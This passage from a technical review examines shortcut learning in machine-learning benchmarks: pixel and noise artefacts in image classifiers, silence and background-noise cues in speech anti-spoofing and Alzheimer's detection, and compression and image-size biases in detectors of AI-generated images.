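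Huang and colleagues also computed noise that minimises the training error. On CIFAR-10, this noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean images from 94.8% to 19.9% when each image had its own pattern, and from 95.0% to 16.4% when each class shared one. Early stopping did not help. They believed that the separate patterns worked differently from the shared ones because the separate patterns had no explicit correlation with the label.

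Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that the label can be predicted from the separate patterns. ("Availability" in their title means whether data is usable for training, not how easily a model learns a feature.) They trained a linear classifier on the noise from four such methods, without the images. Its accuracy on the training data was 100% for the noise from Huang and colleagues' method and 91.5% for the least separable noise. A linear classifier reached 49.9% on the clean images.

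To check that linear separability was enough to explain the effect, Yu and colleagues generated random patterns that a linear classifier could separate, without using any image or network. Training on images with these patterns added reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.7% to 13.5%. When they added patterns to only one of the ten classes, the artefact displaced what the network would have learned about that class alone. The network recognised 2.7% of the clean images in that class and 94.7% of those in the others.

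Like the coloured-digit experiments, these experiments don't show whether the model learned the noise because it was easy to learn or because it predicted the class almost perfectly, which the images did not.

### One pixel in fifty thousand

The smallest artefact in this literature is a single pixel. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 50,176 pixels and replaced one pixel in each. The pixel's position and colour varied slightly around values that depended on the class. In other experiments they used black and white specks whose density depended on the class, or a random shift in brightness.

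Two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, were almost perfect in the matched test with each artefact. Removing the artefact reduced accuracy nearly to chance, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better with the single pixel. Swapping the pixels or specks between classes reduced accuracy to chance or below.

Training VGG-16 on unaltered pictures first did not prevent it from relying on the pixel. It reached almost 90% accuracy on those pictures and then continued training on pictures with the pixel. Afterwards, its accuracy was 0% when the pixels were swapped and close to chance when they were removed. In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had the pixel. The network learned the other seven normally, but it did not apply what it had learned about shapes to the three classes with the pixel.

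If a feature's availability depends on its size, it is hard to explain why a network would rely on a single pixel, since no feature could take up less of the picture. The pixel's high predictivity is the likelier explanation, and a further test supports this. When only 90% of the training images contained the pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, and it rose further as the share of marked training images fell. Even when that share was down to 70%, accuracy was still below the roughly 90% reached by a network that had never trained with the pixel.

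Instead of testing people in this study, Malhotra and colleagues rely on earlier psychological experiments, which show that people recognise objects mainly by shape. They also remark that people can hardly tell the noise patterns apart. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) directly compared people and convolutional networks learning in the same unfamiliar environment. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even those that were better predictors. They also learned from only one of several predictive features, much as the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments did. Their preference for shape nevertheless protects them from an artefact like the pixel.

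### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut relies on detail at a particular scale. In a picture, specks and single pixels are high spatial frequencies, and gradual changes in brightness are low ones. In sound, a shortcut might use only frequencies above a certain pitch.

A high-frequency artefact can be easy for a network to learn, because a simple filter followed by a threshold can detect fine noise. Pezeshki and colleagues cite work showing that networks learn low frequencies first, while Huang and colleagues cite work showing that they pick up high-frequency components of images. These findings are compatible because the first is about the function from input to output, which starts out smooth, and the second is about the input itself.

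Malhotra and colleagues tested the role of fine detail by replacing the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges and bars of a certain width. With a filter wavelength of four or five pixels, specks and single pixels no longer affected the network's decisions. The brightness shift still had some effect, probably because most of it was a uniform change that such filters do not remove. The filters also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from about 95% to 70%, partly because they discard colour and fine detail useful for the task.

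Coarse patterns can be more effective than fine ones. Yu and colleagues built their noise from uniform patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Without the patches, the noise did little harm to networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, as most image networks are.

### Architecture and learning rate

If availability depends on the learner, some networks should be more prone to shortcuts than others. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compared three kinds of network on four collections of small images. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another, were more susceptible than convolutional and fully connected networks. This difference may be due as much to the task as to the architecture. Transformers usually need a lot of data to learn about objects, so the phenomenon may have been harder for them to learn from small collections.

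Other comparisons give no consistent ranking of models. Shah and colleagues found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied completely on the simplest feature. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, VGG-11, the shallowest of four networks, kept the highest accuracy on clean images in three of four datasets, which fits the finding that depth increases the bias. On CIFAR-10 it reached 28.3%, against 10.6% for the much deeper DenseNet-121. But in the speech experiments, mu-law coding misled the classical statistical model badly and the neural network hardly at all. Which features are easy to extract depends on the input a model receives, and the two speech detectors used different representations of the sound.

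*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether the precision of a cue predicts how much models rely on it within each of three families, convolutional networks, transformers and large pre-trained image models, rather than which architecture is best. It focuses on images in which texture and object indicate different classes, and also uses versions that suppress one or the other.

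The evidence on learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the parameters, also conflicts. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* reports that a large learning rate makes all three kinds of network rely more on shortcuts, while a small one makes them rely more on features relevant to the class. Shah and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size and two other settings without finding a network that used the complex features. Their search had a good chance of finding one, because they selected networks by validation accuracy, which the complex features would have raised from 95% to 100% in their data. A smaller learning rate may help when the artefact is only slightly easier to learn than the phenomenon. In an ordinary benchmark, however, the artefact usually raises the validation score, so tuning the learning rate on that score may increase reliance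 on the artefact.

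## How do silence and background noise give the answer away in speech benchmarks?

ASVspoof 2019, the benchmark that Sahidullah and colleagues altered with noise, already had an artefact that correlated with class. Its human recordings begin and end with much more silence than most of its synthetic ones. People take a moment to start speaking, and the recordings include that pause. Text-to-speech systems usually start speaking immediately, partly because developers trim the silence from the training recordings.

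In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) measured how well the length of the silence at the start of a recording separates real from synthetic speech. They trained a small neural network on only that length, in seconds. Its equal error rate was 15.12% on the test data and 31.09% on the development data, which researchers use to choose between models. The network did better on the test data because ten of the thirteen synthesis methods there leave very little silence. Most of the test methods were absent from the training data, while the development methods were the same as those in training, so this result would normally be taken as a sign of good generalisation.

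Müller and colleagues then trained three ordinary detectors on the sound itself. With whole recordings, the error rates were 5.87%, 7.48% and 8.33%. When the researchers trimmed the silence from both ends, the rates rose to between 26% and 28%, well above that of the network that received only one number. The error rate of RawNet2, an established detector that works on the raw waveform, rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when they trained it on trimmed speech, although it is unclear whether they trimmed the test recordings too.

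These detectors may have learned more than silence. One of the three, a convolutional network, had an error rate of only 0.68% on the development data after training on trimmed speech, so it could recognise the familiar synthesis methods without the silence. On the test data its error rate was 26.27%. Silence seems to have mattered most for the unfamiliar methods, and the benchmark's test score is supposed to measure performance on those.

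### How much silence, and what it contains

A recording also contains pauses between words. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, split each recording into 10-millisecond frames and calculated the share without speech. This share averaged about 40% in human recordings and was much lower for most text-to-speech systems. It was not much lower for voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another and so keeps the pauses in the original speech.

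The share of silence, used alone as a detection score, gave error rates between 0.2% and 7.9% for the ten text-to-speech methods in the test data. For the three voice-conversion methods, the error rates were 46% to 47%, close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the content of the silence also differs. A human pause contains breathing, small lip sounds and room noise, which synthesis methods reproduce badly or not at all. To separate the amount of silence from its content, they trained and tested three detectors on altered versions of ASVspoof 2019. The detectors were AASIST again and two convolutional networks, SENet and LCNN, that work on a frequency representation of the sound. The table gives equal error rates on the test data, in per cent.

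| Alteration | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.14 | 6.76 | 1.59 |
| All silence cut from test data only | 25.5 | 28.7 | 23.8 |
| All silence cut from training and test data | 20.1 | 26.4 | 21.0 |
| Speech masked, only silence left | 6.24 | 18.5 | 11.2 |
| Silence replaced by zeros, length kept | 3.44 | 4.66 | 2.50 |

SENet had an error rate of only 6.24% with all the speech masked. On the development data, AASIST had a lower error rate without the speech (0.15%) than with it (0.47%), so silence alone was enough to identify the synthesis methods it had trained on.

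Replacing the silence with zeros hurt AASIST's performance much less than cutting it out, so AASIST depends more on where the pauses are and how long they last than on what they contain. This fits the earlier experiments by Sahidullah and colleagues, where blanking the pauses hardly affected AASIST, since blanking a pause leaves its length unchanged.

Removing the silence also shows which synthetic speech the detectors can recognise by other means. The test method A10 uses Tacotron 2, a neural text-to-speech model whose output has no silence at either end. AASIST's error rate on A10 rose from 1.24% to 45.6% when silence was removed from the training and test data. On A08, another text-to-speech method, it stayed below 0.4%. This difference is not visible in the overall score on unaltered data.

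Cutting every pause and joining the remaining pieces may also damage the speech, which could explain part of the increase in error. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the speech untouched and adding silence from human recordings to the start and end of the synthetic test recordings. SENet's error rate rose from 1.14% to 23.05%, and AASIST's from 1.59% to 15.88%. An attacker could make the same change with ordinary audio software.

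### Training and testing with and without silence

A detector trained on untrimmed speech might fail on trimmed speech only because trimmed speech is unfamiliar to it. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, tested all four combinations of trimmed and untrimmed training and test data. They used WavLM Base, a speech encoder with twelve main layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new numerical representation of the sound. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier on each layer's output, with five training runs per setting.

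In the ASVspoof 2019 test data, the median silence at the start is 0.77 seconds for human recordings and 0.05 seconds for synthetic ones. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to predict a class, was trained on the lengths of the silence at both ends. Its error rate was 18.82% when everything at least 30 decibels quieter than the loudest moment counted as silence, and 23.40% with a threshold of 40 decibels.

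On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures, the same two classifiers had error rates of 49.20% and 58.39%. The median silence at the start of its recordings is 0.00 seconds for human speech and 0.24 seconds for synthetic speech. In-the-Wild resembles a weak, unintended reversed test because the longer silence is now in the other class.

For the detectors, Elabid and Arar trimmed silence from both ends of the recordings at 40 decibels and kept the pauses in between. The table shows the equal error rates, in per cent, for one version of the classifier on layer 4.

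| Training data | Test data | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.48 | 18.26 |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.75 | 17.63 |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.37 | 16.93 |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99 | 15.08 |

The classifier trained on untrimmed speech had five times the error rate when the silence was trimmed from its test data. Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain this, because the classifier trained on trimmed speech did slightly better on untrimmed speech than on trimmed speech. Across all layers, trimming the test data raised the error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points for classifiers trained with silence, but by only 0.1 to 4.1 points for those trained without it.

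Trimming also tended to help on In-the-Wild, although it always hurt on ASVspoof 2019. This is the expected pattern if the silence is useful only within the benchmark, but the evidence is weaker here. In-the-Wild has only 54 speakers in each class, and for layer 4 the improvement was about three points, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. With trimming in both training and testing, the improvement was statistically clear in 11 of the 24 combinations of layer and classifier version.

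Silence can also distort the ranking of an encoder's layers by error rate, which researchers use to find where the encoder represents the traces of synthesis. Elabid and Arar compared the rankings with and without silence using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On ASVspoof 2019, tau was 0.58, which means that about 52 of the 66 pairs formed by twelve layers kept their order and 14 switched. Without silence, layer 5 remained the best, but layer 1 fell from sixth place to last as its error rate rose from 3.15% to 15.97%. A study that ranked the layers on untrimmed speech would have credited layer 1 with much more information about synthesis than it provides without the silence.

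Trimming at 40 decibels leaves some of the cue in place. A faint click before the first word can stop the trimming early, so the silence after the click remains. A classifier that received only the lengths of the remaining silence still had an error rate of about 33% to 36%. Stricter trimming removes more silence but may also remove some speech. At a threshold of 15 decibels, trimming shortened human recordings by a median of 54%, and the best layer changed from 5 to 6.

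### Is short silence a legitimate cue?

Many text-to-speech systems produce less silence than people do, so a detector that responds to short silence has arguably found a genuine sign of synthesis. Müller and colleagues consider it legitimate to use the content of silence, because a synthesiser probably can't imitate it perfectly, but they object to a benchmark in which the length of silence alone indicates the class.

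The length of the silence is a poor sign that speech is synthetic because it depends on how someone prepared the file. Trimming the silence or adding a second of it doesn't change whether the voice is human. If such an edit reverses the detector's decision, the detector was responding to how the file was prepared.

The length of the silence can vary even within one synthesis method. Zhang and colleagues found that speech made with Tacotron 2 had far less silence than human speech in ASVspoof 2019, but about as much as human speech in FAD, another collection of fake audio. They attribute such exceptions to differences in how people collected the data and implemented the method. In-the-Wild, where synthetic recordings start with longer silence than human ones, also fits this explanation.

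Short silence would be a good cue for sorting unedited output from the same synthesisers. But ASVspoof's detectors are supposed to protect voice authentication from attackers, who choose how much silence to leave in their audio.

It is harder to judge whether the content of silence is a shortcut, because a missing breath may be a real trace of synthesis, but the background noise in a pause also depends on the microphone and the room. Zhang and colleagues trained their detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on ASVspoof 2015, an older benchmark in the same series. SENet's error rate fell from 45.09% to 13.15% when they replaced the silence in the recordings with zeros. Apparently it had learned a shortcut from the pauses that held in the 2019 data but not in the 2015 data. AASIST had trained on the same benchmark, but its error rate was about 2% with or without the original silence.

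### Zeros at the start of genuine recordings

An earlier benchmark in the series, ASVspoof 2017, tests for replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of a person's voice to a system that identifies speakers. The task is to tell the original recordings from the replayed ones. Chettri and Sturm, in *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, found that genuine recordings began with silence made up of samples of exactly zero, while replayed ones did not, probably because re-recording adds at least a little noise.

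Chettri and Sturm fooled the detectors by manipulating this cue. In the doctoral thesis *Voice biometric system security*, Chettri found that a convolutional network about as good as the winner of the 2017 competition based its decisions largely on the first few milliseconds of a recording. Those milliseconds come before anyone speaks, so they contain very little of the loudspeaker and room acoustics that a replay detector should respond to.

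By 2020, more than 60 papers had used the benchmark. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020) noted in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems* that none of them had examined why the detectors seemed to work. They marked where speech starts and ends in the recordings, and detectors that used these marks were harder to manipulate with the artefacts.

### Do newer benchmarks still have the fault?

ASVspoof 2021 has the same silence shortcut as ASVspoof 2019. Müller and colleagues submitted scores based only on the length of the initial silence and got error rates of 19.93% and 17.42% on its two tasks for synthetic speech. This is not surprising, since one of these tasks uses the same synthesis methods as the 2019 test data. According to Elabid and Arar, the organisers had included hidden test sets with the non-speech parts removed. The best systems in the competition did worse on these sets, especially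 with text-to-speech.

The next edition, ASVspoof 5, has a milder version of the problem. Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues (2024), in *ASASVIcomtech*, checked its training and development data before entering the competition. Most of the 182,357 training recordings begin with speech immediately. The rest are either human or come from two of the eight synthesis methods. Length also helps distinguish human from synthetic speech in the training data, because human recordings are spread evenly between 10 and 20 seconds while synthetic ones cluster around 11.

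In the development data, initial silence is negligible and unrelated to class, and most classes have a similar spread of recording lengths. A detector that relied on either cue would therefore do badly on these data, and its developers could notice the problem. Developers had much less warning with ASVspoof 2019, because the silence rule also worked on its development data. Martín-Doñas and colleagues avoided both cues in their own network by using six-second excerpts, taken from random positions in training and from the middle in testing. They did not analyse the evaluation data that decided the competition.

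Some dataset builders now look for such artefacts before publishing their data. *STOPA* (2025), which introduced a database for tracing which system produced a fake recording, compared silence, peak level, length and energy, and removed the silence from both ends of each recording. It then ran a speech recogniser over the trimmed recordings to check that the speech was still intelligible.

Bitrate, the amount of data per second of sound, can also reveal an audio file's class. *Is synthetic voice detection research going into the right direction?* reports that simple considerations about bitrate were enough for effective detection. Bitrate may partly reflect how much silence a file contains, because silence takes up very little space in a compressed file.

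### Alzheimer's disease in the pauses

Researchers have also tried to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech, often using the Pitt corpus, in which patients and healthy older people describe the "Cookie Theft" drawing. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a pre-trained speech network, on parts of these recordings. To test the stretches without speech, they joined them together and used the first 35 seconds. They did the same with recordings in Mandarin and with ADReSS and ADReSSo, two competition datasets made from Pitt recordings by removing noise and evening out the volume. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

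| Data | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Stretches without speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, noise reduced and volume normalised | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| Mandarin, noise reduced and volume normalised | 80.7 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| ADReSS | 80.7 | not tested | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo | 77.7 | not tested | 61.3 |

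In the original Pitt recordings, the stretches without speech predicted the diagnosis better than the participant's speech did. Noise reduction and volume normalisation lowered the accuracy from 98.9% to 63.1%. People with Alzheimer's may well pause more, but these steps leave the length of the pauses unchanged, so the network must have been using the background noise or its level.

The remaining 63.1% is probably no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues kept one recording per person from 168 patients and 99 healthy participants, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time. The 61.3% for ADReSSo is harder to explain by guessing, because that dataset is almost balanced and, with 235 recordings, the result is about three standard errors above guessing. Some of the cue may have remained in ADReSSo after cleaning.

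Liu and colleagues also trained the network only on participants' speech and then tested it on the interviewer's voice. It identified the participant's diagnosis correctly in 83.1% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. The interviewer does not have the patient's disease, but was recorded in the same room with the same microphone. The interviewer's behaviour, which noise reduction would not remove, may also contribute a little. *Linguistic Features Extracted by GPT-4 Improve Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024) notes that prompts such as "Is there anything else?" are more frequent in recordings of patients.

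These results cast doubt on earlier studies that used the original recordings, including one that, according to Liu and colleagues, reached an accuracy of 94.2%. Four audio-only studies that used the cleaned competition data reached between 73% and 79%.

The makers of ADReSS matched patients and controls by age and gender, and *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020) explains that they normalised the volume to control for differences such as microphone placement. But *Linguistic Features Extracted by GPT-4 Improve Alzheimer's Disease Detection* found that the noise removal had also deleted substantial amounts of speech, leaving several files with little or no intelligible voice from the participant. ADReSS may therefore underestimate how well speech predicts the disease, while the original recordings greatly overestimate it.

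The noise may have returned in ADReSS-M, a competition dataset released in 2023. According to *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026), it uses the same speech samples as ADReSSo but without preprocessing. If its English recordings are the original Pitt files, they should contain the background noise that revealed the diagnosis in 98.9% of cases. Repeating the test on the stretches without speech would show whether they do.

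## Do detectors of AI-generated images detect file compression instead?

Benchmarks for detecting AI-generated images often have an artefact like the silence in ASVspoof 2019. The photographs usually come from the web, where most are JPEG files, and their sizes vary with the camera and cropping. The generated images come straight from software that produces one or a few fixed sizes. Researchers tend to save them as PNG files, a lossless format that keeps every pixel unchanged.

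JPEG saves space by discarding detail. The encoder splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a "quantisation table" and rounds the result. If the strength is 37 and the table entry is 10, the encoder stores 4, and the decoder turns this back into 40. After decoding, the strengths of that pattern cluster at multiples of 10, many fine patterns have vanished, and faint edges can appear where blocks meet. A lower quality setting, on a scale up to 100, uses larger table entries and leaves stronger traces. Converting the file to PNG afterwards preserves these traces, because PNG stores the decoded pixels exactly.

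### Two compression tests

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six datasets for detecting generated images. All six combined mostly JPEG-compressed photographs with generated images in PNG format. In one dataset, the photographs were also PNG files, but most had been converted from JPEG.

Grommelt and colleagues then tested detectors on GenImage, one of the largest of these benchmarks. Each of its eight parts combines images from a different generator with a nearly equal number of ImageNet photographs, most of which have a JPEG quality of 96. Researchers usually train a detector on one part and test it on all eight to measure how well it works on generators that weren't in its training data. Grommelt and colleagues did this with the image network ResNet50 and reproduced the published results, with near-perfect accuracy on the generator used in training and poor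 accuracy on many others.

The first test measured the detectors' accuracy on compressed test images. Even at quality 95, where people can hardly see the compression, accuracy averaged only 53.9% over all combinations of training and test parts. At quality 60, it averaged 50.6%. The detectors now mistook many generated images for photographs but rarely made the opposite error.

This result has two possible explanations. Compression adds JPEG traces, which a detector may have learned to associate with photographs. It also removes fine detail, which may include traces left by the image generator. Either effect would make a generated image look more like a photograph to the detector.

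For the second test, Grommelt and colleagues therefore used photographs, taking uncompressed portraits from the FFHQ collection and compressing them step by step. The table shows how often the detector trained on the Midjourney part recognised them as photographs.

| File | PNG | JPEG 95 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 80 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 80.45 | 94.84 | 98.93 | 99.95 | 99.99 | 100.0 |

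A photograph contains no traces of generation that compression could destroy. If the detector had responded only to such traces, compressing photographs would not have led it to classify more of them as real. The detector may have mistaken fine detail in a fifth of the uncompressed portraits for a sign of generation, and compression may have removed that detail. In that case, it would still be relying on compression, because it would be treating detail that JPEG files lack as a sign of generation.

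Grommelt and colleagues report this second test for only one of their detectors, but retraining supports the same conclusion for the others. They selected photographs of quality 96, compressed the generated training images to the same quality and trained the detectors again. Average accuracy on test images of quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%, so the original detectors had missed traces of generation that were still there. At quality 60 it rose only from 50.6% to 55.1%, so strong compression probably destroys many of the traces, which is consistent with the first explanation. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) also introduced the bias in both directions, compressing either the real or the generated training images. Compressing an image then moved a detector's score towards the class that had been compressed in training.

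### Image size

The generators in GenImage produce square images of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels a side, while many of the photographs measure around 450 pixels. The software scales every image to 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to ResNet50, but scaling leaves traces whose strength depends on the original size.

Grommelt and colleagues looked for this shortcut by testing the detectors on photographs of different sizes. They had to use the detectors retrained on equally compressed images, because the original ones recognised photographs of every size almost perfectly by their compression, which hid any effect of size. The retrained detectors made more errors on photographs about the same size as the generated images they were trained on. For example, the detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images recognised most photographs but made more errors on those measuring 100 to 150 pixels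 on one side. The detector for Stable Diffusion, whose 512-pixel images are close in size to most of the photographs, showed no clear pattern.

Grommelt and colleagues then removed both biases for the three generators with 512-pixel output. They used only photographs of quality 96 with sides between 450 and 550 pixels, and matched the numbers of real and generated images for each kind of object. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer network. They also changed how they prepared the images, cropping them before scaling, which may explain some of the gain.

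The gain in accuracy across generators at first surprised Grommelt and colleagues, because the compression difference exists in every part of GenImage and a detector that relied on it should have done well on all of them. Matching the compression alone improved accuracy across generators only slightly. They suggest that the detectors had to learn more durable traces once the easy cue was gone. Another possible reason they give is that diffusion models trained on JPEG files imitate compression traces in their output. The biased detectors may have learned to tell real compression from these imitations, which differ between generators.

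One result became worse after the correction. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points of accuracy on images from Wukong. Their very high accuracy before the correction had looked like good generalisation to a new generator, but part of it was probably due to image size, since both generators produce 512-pixel images. The smaller training set may also account for part of the drop.

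### Which published comparisons still hold?

Rankings of methods on the original GenImage files don't show which methods would do best on matched files. GenDet, a method designed for this task, had the best published result on the original files, 81.6% after training on one version of Stable Diffusion. Swin-T, an ordinary network, reached 86.8% when it was trained on matched files for the same generator. The choice of files made at least as much difference as the choice of method.

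Testing on uncompressed photographs helps show which methods depend on the difference. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) tested ten published detectors and its own method, ZED, on images from many generators. ZED uses a lossless image compressor trained only on real images, and checks whether a picture is harder or easier to compress than the compressor predicts. For six of the generators, the paper compares the generated images with both JPEG photographs from the COCO collection and uncompressed ones from RAISE. The table averages the AUC over those six.

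| Detector | COCO photographs (JPEG) | RAISE photographs (uncompressed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIRE | 0.997 | 0.426 |
| Corvi2023 | 0.976 | 0.861 |
| DE-FAKE | 0.924 | 0.848 |
| ZED (best version) | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| NPR | 0.914 | 0.525 |

DIRE reconstructs an image with a diffusion model and gives the difference between the image and its reconstruction to a neural network. It is the best of eleven methods with the COCO photographs and the second worst with those from RAISE. Corvi2023, DE-FAKE and ZED keep most of their performance with RAISE, so their lead over weaker methods does not depend on JPEG photographs. The two collections differ in more than compression, and the generated images also differ, so the size of each drop does not measure reliance on JPEG alone.

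Further evidence against DIRE comes from a version that Cozzolino and colleagues tested, which had been trained on bedroom photographs from the LSUN collection and images from a generator called ADM. Its AUC was only 0.520 on ADM images and LSUN photographs, which were close to its training data, but 0.995 on ADM images and photographs from ImageNet. Cozzolino and colleagues count LSUN among the JPEG collections, which seems to contradict the compression explanation, but scaling the LSUN photographs down to 256 pixels may have removed most of the JPEG traces.

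*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) still used DIRE's arrangement of files in its main experiments, with photographs stored as JPEG and generated images as PNG. As a check, the researchers retrained their method on PNG files alone, and it still did well on PNG files and on JPEG files of quality 95 and 75. This supports the method's own score, but it is weaker evidence that the method beats its rivals unless they are retrained in the same way. The check is also weaker if the photographs were once JPEG files, because converting them to PNG does not remove the JPEG traces.

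Biased files can distort a comparison even if the detector never trained on them. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, used 1,500 images from GenImage to audit methods that need no labelled examples. One method uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to encode an image as a smaller set of numbers and decode it. It then uses a second network to measure how much the image changed, assuming that generated images change less.

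With AlexNet as the measure, this method's AUC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 after compression to quality 50. Zhou and Wang attribute the increase to the photographs, which had already been compressed once and so were less affected by further compression. When they saved all images as JPEGs of quality 95 beforehand, the increase shrank from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining increase came from BigGAN's small images.

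Most of their other findings held after this correction. The AUC on images without further compression changed by at most 0.010. The autoencoder method was still best at detecting images from GLIDE. A second method, which adds noise to an image and measures how much a model's internal representation of it changes, still did very well on BigGAN and worse than chance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.400) and Wukong (0.436). The file format therefore does not explain these strengths and weaknesses.

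Image preparation mattered far more. With another network measuring reconstruction error, the autoencoder method's AUC on BigGAN was 0.911 when Zhou and Wang scaled the images to 512 pixels and 0.528 when they kept the original size. Enlarging a 128-pixel image makes it smooth and probably easy to reconstruct, so the higher AUC may largely reflect image size.

### Newer corpora

Compression settings can still separate the classes when every image has the same format and size. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) evaluated a combination of three existing detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces made by the generator StyleGAN, all JPEG files of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. After a reviewer asked about compression, the researchers examined 250 files from each class. All 250 photographs had the same quantisation table, with entries that added up to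 1,483, and all 250 generated images had another, with entries that added up to 375. A JPEG file stores its table in the header, so a program could separate these classes without reading the pixels.

The detectors were trained on other data, so this difference does not prove that they used compression, but it makes several results impossible to interpret. The best single detector had an AUC of 0.996 on the faces but 0.456 on a second corpus of 80 screenshots. Singh and colleagues point out that the detectors may have failed on the screenshots because these were an unfamiliar kind of image, or because they lacked a compression cue that the faces supplied. Singh and colleagues have not repeated the test with both classes of faces compressed identically, which would help to distinguish these explanations. The comparison between single detectors and a combination refitted to the faces is also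 uncertain, since the refitting could have given more weight to detectors that respond to compression.

In the Chameleon benchmark, whose generated images had fooled human annotators, the photographs and generated images differ in size. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that all 14,863 photographs are exactly 500 pixels wide, compared with only one of the 11,170 generated images. Width alone gives an AUC of 1.000, while file format and quantisation table together give only 0.535, so an audit that checked compression but not size would have found almost no difference between the classes. The researchers built a corrected version by giving each generated image the dimensions of a randomly chosen photograph.

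Some benchmark builders now standardise the files before publication. *TextFake* (2026), a benchmark of 20,000 text-heavy images, removes the metadata and saves every image as a JPEG of quality 99. This hides the original format, but such light compression probably leaves many traces of earlier, stronger compression in the pixels.

Saving every image as a JPEG can create a new artefact, because images that were already JPEGs then go through JPEG compression twice. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a dataset in which the photographs were WebP files, another compressed format, and the generated images were JPEGs. Converting both to JPEG could have made double JPEG compression a sign of generation.

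A difference in compression does not always become a shortcut. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) compressed real videos with MPEG-4 Part 2 and generated videos with H.264. Only one network's accuracy changed noticeably compared with using H.264 for both. Both methods discard detail, so they may differ less than JPEG and PNG do, or the generated videos may have been easy to recognise by other means.

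Building a detector that ignores compression altogether is also difficult, because the detector must find faint traces in the pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) compared general-purpose image networks and found that those most sensitive to how a file had been processed were also good at detecting generated images.

### Restoring the background of an edited photograph

Even when real and generated images are compressed identically, the generated ones can carry a processing trace that has little to do with their content. Many generators are latent diffusion models, which work on the compact code of an autoencoder and then decode it into pixels. When people use these models for inpainting, which fills in a selected part of a photograph, the decoder redraws the whole picture and slightly alters even the parts outside the selection.

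Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested whether detectors respond to the new content or to this redrawing. They made an inpainted version of each of 30,000 photographs, then made a third version by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the selected area, a step they call inpainting exchange. The generated content is the same in both edited versions, and all three versions went through the same JPEG compression. The table gives the detectors' accuracy, in per cent, at telling each kind of edited image from the originals.

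| Detector | Ordinary inpainting | Original background restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2 | 55.4 |
| DDA | 97.6 | 58.4 |
| B-Free | 97.4 | 81.1 |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6 | 55.5 |

Corvi2023 had performed well on uncompressed photographs, but here its performance fell almost to chance. DDA's did too, although DDA, like B-Free, had been trained on closely matched real and generated images to avoid such biases.

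B-Free's 81.1% depends on the larger edits. In about three quarters of the images, the selected area covers at most a fifth of the picture, and on these its accuracy was 56%. Edit size can't explain the difference between the two versions, although small edits are harder to detect. For edits covering up to 5% of the picture, B-Free detected 95% of the ordinary inpainted images and 51% of those with the background restored.

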